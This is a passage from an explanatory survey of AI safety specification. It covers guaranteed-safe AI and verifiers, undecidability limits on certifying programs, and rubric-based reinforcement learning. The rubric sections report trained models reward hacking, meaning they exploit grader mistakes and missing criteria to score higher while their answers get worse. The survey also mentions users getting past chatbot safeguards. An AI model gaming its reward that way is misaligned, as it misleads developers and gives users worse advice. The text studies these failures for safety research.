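Carlini thinks alignment researchers have a harder task, because his field at least had the simple objective of classifying each picture by its original label. Yet that objective failed for the altered digits, as he knew from the paper he co-authored with Tramèr. For many of the things a language model should never do, nobody has even an imperfect formula. Carlini fears that researchers will claim robustness without defining it, and that nobody will be able to check their claims. He advised them to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

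An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be, because there are far fewer possible texts than images. But he said he could test an image defence in two days, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

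## Rules backed by proof: what can and cannot be certified

The proof for the certified digit classifier was sound, but it used the wrong notion of similarity and covered only pictures close to a given one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world. They propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that a system will follow a stated safety rule, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

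They argue that testing can't establish this, because testers may miss problems that others find later. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They take civil engineering as their example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

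### A model, a rule and a proof

A guaranteed safe system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of an AI and a world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
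- A verifier calculates or bounds that number and supplies a certificate, such as a proof, that others can check.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens or poisons, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

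Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof, as long as people trust the checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. An optimiser always has a reason to seek more of a reward that can keep rising, but it has nothing more to gain from a rule once it has fully satisfied it. This removes one incentive to exploit flaws in the definition, though a system that also has a task to do still gains from shortcuts that the rule fails to exclude.

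### Who defines "harm"?

The main objection is that words such as "harm" have no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Any simpler measure used in place of harm would be subject to Goodhart's law.

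They offer three replies. Many useful rules don't mention harm, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password. Designers can also make a rule stricter than necessary, so that it excludes everything harmful along with much that is harmless. And a rule for a whole system can be easier to state than rules for its parts. Nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly identifying a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit anything.

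These replies work for narrow machines, but they don't define harm for a general assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from the causal definition that compares a person's outcome with a default. They concede that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Their short version also simplifies causation to what would have happened otherwise, the test that wrongly counts Batman's heart attack as harmless.

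They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective, so theirs isn't the only one with this difficulty. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers a different formal objective, but a weaker one to someone who would have people judge difficult cases one by one, and it doesn't make the definition correct. Their more promising suggestion is that AI systems could criticise draft specifications and find cases where two drafts give different results.

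### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the DNA machine has a simpler rule, never to make a sequence on a list of known pathogens. At least three different things can go wrong:

- The rule misstates the target concept. Someone orders a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and the machine makes it without breaking the rule.
- The rule is right, but the verifier can't prove that the machine obeys it. The software would in fact never make a listed sequence, yet nobody finds a proof.
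- The world model is wrong. It assumes that the machine assembles exactly the sequence that the software requests, but a worn valve sometimes changes the order.

A stronger prover would not help with the new pathogen or the worn valve, because in both cases the machine can make something deadly even when the certificate is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that a system obeys a rule for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then obeys the rule in reality with probability at least

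(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 1,000, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The bound ε must also hold in the situations the system itself brings about. An optimiser that plans with the model may choose a plan precisely because the model is wrong about it, so an error rate measured in ordinary conditions could be much too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues would limit the damage from a wrong world model by monitoring the system for signs of error and handing control to a simpler, trusted backup if any appear. They would model people as a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover every one. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That's true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't read or check.

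### Why some true claims have no proof

Better measurements can improve a world model, but no technology can remove every gap in proof. This limit goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on whether a program will ever halt, or finish running. The argument assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory.

1. Suppose a program D could always tell, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually halt.
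2. Write another program, G, that reads the text of a program and asks D whether that program would halt when given its own text. If D answers yes, G runs forever. If D answers no, G halts.
3. Now give G its own text. If D answers that G will halt, G runs forever, and if D answers that G will run forever, G halts. D is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will do so. If one could, people could solve the halting problem by running the procedure alongside the program and waiting until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would.

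Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. One such property is sending an email at some point.

1. Choose any program M for which you want to know whether it halts.
2. Build a new program that runs M out of sight and sends an email if M halts.
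3. The new program sends an email if and only if M halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program will send an email would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for other properties if the new program does something else when M halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that people already have a judge function, a program that marks each output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. Even then, no verifier can tell, for every possible AI, whether the judge function would accept all its outputs.

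A proof that an AI follows a rule must cover every input. If the AI always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2^L inputs, although at 100 bits that is already about 10^30. It takes far less computation to run the judge function on each output and replace any that fails with a standard output that passes. This guarantees that every final output passes, for any AI that always halts, however it works internally. Melo and colleagues recognise that the hard part is then the judge function, so the remaining problem is to define which outputs should pass.

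A better search doesn't remove the limit either. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers an AI that proposes ways to break a program and a mechanical checker that tries each one. If an attack works, anyone can confirm it. If the AI stops after a set number of attempts and reports that no attack exists, it will be wrong about infinitely many programs. A better AI finds more attacks in the same number of attempts, but its failure to find one is still not a reliable proof of safety for programs in general.

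### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these results to a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. Pérez-Acle's paper, from November 2026, and Kang and Kim's are both preprints, posted before peer review.

The gatekeeper may read each program's code and has no time limit. It has one rulebook for programs it may allow and another for programs it must refuse. A rulebook is checkable if every program it covers has a certificate that a machine can check in finite time, and sound if it never misclassifies a program. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.

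A sound, checkable rulebook can cover every program that breaks the rule against opening the safe. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that long. But no such rulebook can cover every program that obeys the rule. Suppose a program simulates another program M and opens the safe if and only if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a rulebook that covered all safe programs would let the gatekeeper confirm that M runs forever in every case where it does, which is impossible.

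Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The program therefore leaves the safe closed if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so every test so far supports approving the program, but passing tests can't prove that it will never open the safe.

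Pérez-Acle adds that no rulebook can certify this program unless someone proves the conjecture. By his own definitions, this is slightly too strong, because a rulebook could simply list the program as safe, and that rulebook would be sound if the conjecture is true. But nobody could know it was sound without a proof of the conjecture. The theorem rules out a rulebook that certifies every safe program, but it doesn't imply that there is a particular safe program no rulebook can certify.

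For any sound rulebook, though, Pérez-Acle can construct a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checker. People who know the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe and extend the rulebook to certify it, but the extended rulebook will fail to certify another program of the same kind.

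Two other rules are even harder to certify, because no sound, checkable rulebook can cover all the programs that obey them, and none can cover all the programs that break them. The first rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. If the program has published a number for one value of the secret but nothing yet for the other, it may be leaking the secret or just running slowly. The second rule is that the program must eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't show that it will answer the next, and a long delay doesn't prove that it will never answer.

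### Exactly defined, but not always provable

None of these rules is hard to define. "Never open the safe" means that for every number t, the program doesn't open the safe within t steps. That definition is short and exact, and it has no counterexamples if opening the safe is what people want to prevent. But no method of proof works for every safe program. The problem with "harm" comes earlier, because people may have no exact definition to give the verifier. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that his forbidden action is a specified event, not a model of harm, so his theorem isn't evidence that harm can't be defined.

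The theorem rules out a sound method that clears every safe program, but many safe programs can still be proven safe. For example, a gatekeeper can clear any program whose code contains no instruction for opening the safe. The claim in Pérez-Acle's abstract that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is therefore too strong.

If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can find out whether it opens the safe by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives well before the limit is wrong. For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers helps little. A program with only 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, and an always-correct checker may need roughly that many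 steps.

For a rule like this one, the gatekeeper may not need to decide in advance whether the program will break it. It can run the program in a closed environment and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. But this works only if the gatekeeper can recognise the action, which is easy if the action is opening a safe and much harder if it is giving harmful advice.

The gatekeeper can also refuse any program it can't certify as safe. Its list of allowed programs must then include every program it is obliged to allow and none that breaks the rule, but can omit other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. This approach rejects some useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss with a very crude check, which allows a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. In tiny models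 with three possible states, the check allowed 71.9 per cent of safe programs, and with five states only 47.3 per cent.

Rule writers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring a visible action. For example, a certificate can show that a program publishes a signed statement before it does anything else, because a short record of the run is enough to check this and nothing that happens later can change the result.

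### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To see how often these difficulties arise without an adversary, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He ran the programs for a fixed number of steps and counted how many unsafe ones a short test would have let through. For programs of 24 instructions, the results were as follows:

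| Steps tested | Unsafe programs wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Most programs that ever opened the safe did so within the first few steps.

However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected some of the programs that obeyed the rule about secrets, up to 0.37 per cent. Pérez-Acle examined the programs that the longer tests wrongly rejected and found that each published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

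These figures support his conclusion that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it. But he left out the programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine, which are the ones most likely to resemble the Goldbach program. Random instructions are also a poor guide to what a capable AI would write, especially one with a reason to get past the gatekeeper. In another simulation, he built programs to defeat eight checkers. Only the checker that used the whole time limit was ever right about the program written against it.

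### A conclusion that goes beyond its theorem

Another preprint, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), reaches a broader conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan writes each case as a string x containing the AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow, and lets P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy.

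The theorem is that, for any sound formal theory, there is a size beyond which the theory can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

If the theory could prove such a statement for a very large n, a small program could search the theory's proofs until it found a proof of that statement, then print x. But then x would have low complexity, which contradicts the statement.

From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given complexity, but that doesn't follow. A verifier has to prove only that x complies, whereas the theorem concerns proving that x complies and is also complex. The difficulty lies entirely in proving that x is complex, since Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold.

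A simple counterexample is a car whose policy is to choose a speed of at most 50 km/h, and whose input is a million bits of noisy camera data. The whole string is very complex, but a verifier can certify every compliant case by checking only the chosen speed. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but the paper already defines a verifier as something that checks such proofs. Pérez-Acle's theorem avoids this flaw because it concerns compliance itself.

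### Certificates in practice

The programme most closely tied to guaranteed safe AI changed direction in 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA described the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

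In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went instead to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Ammann took over as director from David Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for uses such as energy networks and made cybersecurity the priority. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

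Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the method has worked there before. For example, seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including when it ran on a helicopter. Security rules are also often easier to state exactly than a rule against harm.

*Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report, describes a more recent four-week project in which Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security guarantees for parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. People reviewed the key stages. The researchers also tried the method on older versions with known flaws, and the proofs failed. This is a useful test of the specification, because the old versions would have passed if it had been too weak to exclude those flaws. However, the test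 can't reveal a guarantee that nobody thought to specify.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions the proofs rely on. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples to a draft specification, and research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

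## Answer quality written as a checklist and used for training

Nobody has an exact rule for a good answer to a medical question, so nobody can prove that a chatbot will always give one. Developers can still train a chatbot to give good answers if they can score them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. For open questions, many researchers now use a rubric, a checklist of written criteria. A language model called the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the total score is the reward for reinforcement learning.

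Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish rubrics from constitutions, which are general principles that apply to every question. A rubric usually belongs to a single question, and anyone can read it to see why an answer got its score. But it is still a finite definition of a good answer, and training searches for whatever scores best under it.

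### A bad answer with full marks

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

R = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight,

where a negative weight counts by its size. R therefore runs from 0 to 1.

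Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer says to pinch the soft part of the nose (weight 5).
- It says to keep pinching for at least ten minutes (weight 3).
- It says to get medical help if the bleeding doesn't stop (weight 2).

One answer gives all this advice but also tells the person to tilt their head back. It scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1. Tilting the head back makes the blood run down the throat, so the answer is a false inclusion. The grader has made no mistake, because the rubric doesn't mention the head.

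The rubric's writer could add a fourth criterion, with a weight of −5, for telling the person to tilt their head back. The bad answer would then score 10/15, or 0.67, and an answer that says to lean forward would score 15/15, or 1. But an answer that says to lie flat on their back has much the same fault and would still score 1. The writer could penalize that too, but the list of things an answer shouldn't say has no obvious end.

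Grading mistakes can also lead training to favor the wrong answers. In the training method that all the experiments below use, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose three answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, but the first should have scored 0.4. Training makes the first answer more likely, because 0.6 is above the average of 0.5. With the correct score, the average would have been 0.43, and training would have made that answer less likely.

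### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rising reward comes from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. The researchers trained the model twice in each subject, changing only the grader.

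They checked the graders against a panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects, but it cost much more to run, which is partly why many developers use weak graders.

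The panel took no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions per subject and identified the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
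| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The high starting figures may partly reflect noise. A grader may reject a borderline criterion at one test and accept it at the next, so new credits include many close calls. The share most likely rose because the model was learning to exploit the grader's mistakes. If real improvements had simply run out and left mostly noise behind, the weak grader's score would have levelled off too, but it kept rising while the panel's score stalled. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical test with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

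The model trained with the weak grader still improved overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. It then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (a quarter, according to the paper). The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure on which 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and about 75 in science. Since the strong grader agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did, some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. But the researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it,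 which keeps the figures for wrong credits low.

### How graders give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected. They had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence, and then sorted the explanations into three kinds:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0 per cent).** The criterion asks for several things, and the grader accepts an answer with only some of them. If the criterion were "pinch the nose and lean forward", the grader might accept an answer that mentions only pinching.
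- **Unstated content (34.6 per cent).** The grader credits something the answer only hints at. For example, it might treat "nosebleeds can be serious" as advice to get medical help.
- **Loose matching (29.4 per cent).** The grader accepts something related but different, such as pressing the bridge of the nose instead of the soft part.

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were almost the same. This suggests that better graders make the same kinds of mistakes less often, though some of the similarity may come from the language models that explained and sorted the mistakes.

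In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether graders give undeserved credit. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general remarks and left the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 11 percentage points lower when the required content was missing.

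As a remedy, Fan and Yoon ask the grader to score whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and they use only the lowest of the three scores. A grader that hallucinates missing content could still get all three wrong, so they also have a separate model try to answer factual questions using only the chatbot's answer.

Checking every answer with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They showed it the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use the plateau as a signal to stop training. But the measure compares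 the model's behaviour with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric itself is wrong.

### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics by comparing the original model with the medical model they had trained using the strong grader. The three panel members judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, both with and without the rubrics. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8 per cent of the questions. Without them, they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4 per cent. Both methods produced a clear majority on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model's answer when using the rubrics but the original model's when judging without them.

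The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics had the same weakness as the nosebleed example. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, so they don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

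The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is also a written definition of a good answer, and it directly penalises the kind of answer that training had produced. No human experts judged the pairs. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

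A stronger grader reduced the damage even though the rubrics stayed the same. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem mainly to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by doctors, for whether the answer gets the important decision right and states it clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

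The researchers argue that adding up checklist scores lets an answer make up for missing the most important item by earning credit for easy ones. They showed this without training anything, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and checking how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both changes would probably score higher than the original.

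Their remedy is to sort the criteria into groups and count a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose an answer about nosebleeds says to pinch the soft part of the nose for one minute and to get help if the bleeding continues. It misses only the ten-minute criterion, so it scores 7/10 under the ordinary sum. If the two criteria about pinching form one group, the answer loses the points for both and scores 2/10.

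Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group earn no credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 and also beat the ordinary sum on the detailed criteria. Training the model to write answers 42 per cent shorter gave a score of only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

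But even ProRubric remained far below the original model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the reward still adding up the groups. This is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own experiments, in which a version with all the criteria in a single group, and so no groups to add up, reached only 36.9. That version also gave the model less to learn from, because the model's answers to a question often all received the same reward. Still, the result suggests that adding up criteria causes only part of the damage, and that missing criteria may cause much of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. Grouping wouldn't lower the score of the answer that tells people to tilt their heads back, because that answer meets every criterion.

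### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method for finding missing criteria, called RubricArmor, which looks for counterexamples to a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins. It works as follows for each question.

1. A language model writes a first rubric.
2. An attacker writes a complete answer that is meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
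3. A grader checks the answer against each criterion. If the answer passes them all, a quality judge, who sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repairer revises the rubric. The same answer must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer must agree that the change catches the fault without shutting out good answers.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

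In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so it gives the answer full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of questions, with a better and a worse answer to each question. A rubric was right if it scored the better answer higher, and a tie counted as half. The first rubrics were right 70.11 per cent of the time on average, and the repaired ones 77.09 per cent. The best rival method reached 73.97 per cent. On one of the three benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement there came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

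The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults and wrote no answer, accuracy reached 71.69 per cent, a gain less than a quarter of the full method's. On one set of chat questions, this version was less accurate than the first rubrics. When the attacker wrote an answer that passed the rubric without trying to make it bad, accuracy reached 72.80 per cent. The full method gained more than these two versions combined.

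This fits the history of defining knowledge, where a story about ten coins was more effective than a general worry about luck. But without concrete answers to grade, the method also had no way to check that a described fault was real, and it passed every description straight to the repairer. The concrete answers may have helped mainly because they made this check possible.

Better rubrics also led to better training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user questions, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. One model's average score on the hardest HealthBench questions rose from 28.91 to 32.20 with these rubrics, compared with 29.60 when it trained on the first rubrics. The training didn't use the doctors' criteria for those questions. The researchers call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. They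 didn't repeat Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, which would have shown more directly whether the trained models still exploited the rubrics.

### What the plateau shows

Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the process converges on a stable rubric. It may, but a stable rubric can still have counterexamples. A round without an accepted revision can mean any of several things:

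- The attacker couldn't think of a bad answer that would pass.
- The grader failed the answer, perhaps by mistake.
- The quality judge didn't accept that the fault was serious.
- The method confirmed the fault but rejected the repair, so the rubric still has a known counterexample.

A single model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in the main experiment, serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. Only the grader is a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. If Gemini wrongly treated tilting the head back as correct advice for nosebleeds, then as attacker it would have no basis for trying that advice as a fault. As judge, it would probably not count the advice as a fault, and as repairer it might even add it to the rubric. Hiding the rubric from the judge keeps the rubric from influencing its verdict, but doesn't correct an error it shares with the attacker.

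By the researchers' own figures, the finished rubrics were 77.09 per cent accurate, so they failed to favour the better answer in roughly a quarter of cases. Some of these failures came from the grader. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the same rubrics scored 73.63 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini as grader and 79.92 per cent with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Other failures came from the rubrics themselves. When another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, wrote the rubrics, its unrepaired first drafts scored 83.47 per cent with the original grader. Gemini's rubrics had therefore stopped improving well before they were as good as they could be.

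The plateau is evidence of robustness only against a critic of this ability with up to seven rounds to find a fault. A useful next test would be to give the finished rubrics to a different attacker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried five models as rubric writers, but each one also filled every other role except grading, so the only model that attacked a rubric was the one that had written it.

Attacks can also come from a fixed test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues mention ImpossibleRubrics, a benchmark by Qin and colleagues that tests machine-written rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks. An answer that claims to have completed an impossible task must be wrong, so it is a clear counterexample to any rubric that gives it high marks. RubricArmor's experiments didn't include this benchmark, and passing it would be only weak evidence that a rubric can judge answers to ordinary questions,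 where a bad answer may differ from a good one by a single sentence.

### Changing the checklist at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make the rubric's faults harder to exploit without correcting them. At each training step, their method ignores a random selection of the criteria, usually 30 to 50 per cent, and calculates the reward from the rest. Within a step, it scores all answers to a question on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to appear well organised, then raises the reward only in steps that use that criterion.

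Some rubrics contain near-copies of the same criterion, so the trick still earns reward when the method drops one copy. If a requirement appears twice and the method drops each copy with probability 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and it worked better in both medicine and science.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as grader and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions outside the training set. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer.

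Dropout, which ignored about half the criteria at each training step, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score for the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Between steps 400 and 600, the score averaged 50.4 per cent with the full rubric and 57.4 per cent with dropout. The gains in medicine were smaller, at most 3 points. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

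It makes sense that dropout helps only in part, because it weakens tricks that depend on a few criteria but not answers that meet all of them. The advice to tilt the head back meets every criterion, so it would keep full marks however many the method ignored. RubricArmor searches for this kind of answer, so the two methods could work together, though neither group tested the combination.

In the science experiment, stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 per cent, while dropout averaged 57.4 per cent late in training. But the grader's score was still rising when the model peaked, so developers would have needed a better judge, or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues measured, to know when to stop.

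## Written principles for AI behaviour: gaps, conflicts and interpretation

A rubric usually covers one question, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever people ask, so some developers also write a long document on how their models should behave in general. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Such documents can fail in two ways. The text may not settle what the model should do, because it leaves a case open or makes two demands that no single answer can meet. Or the text may be clear, but the model doesn't follow it. Developers can fix the first failure by rewriting the text, but the second calls for better training.

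### Rules, examples and judgement

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of guidance in the Model Spec: fixed limits, defaults for when nobody has stated a preference, criteria for weighing unclear cases, and worked examples. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and if principles from different levels conflict, the higher one wins. The version of 18 August 2026 deals with honesty in several places, including a principle that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" and another that it should point out false premises in a request.

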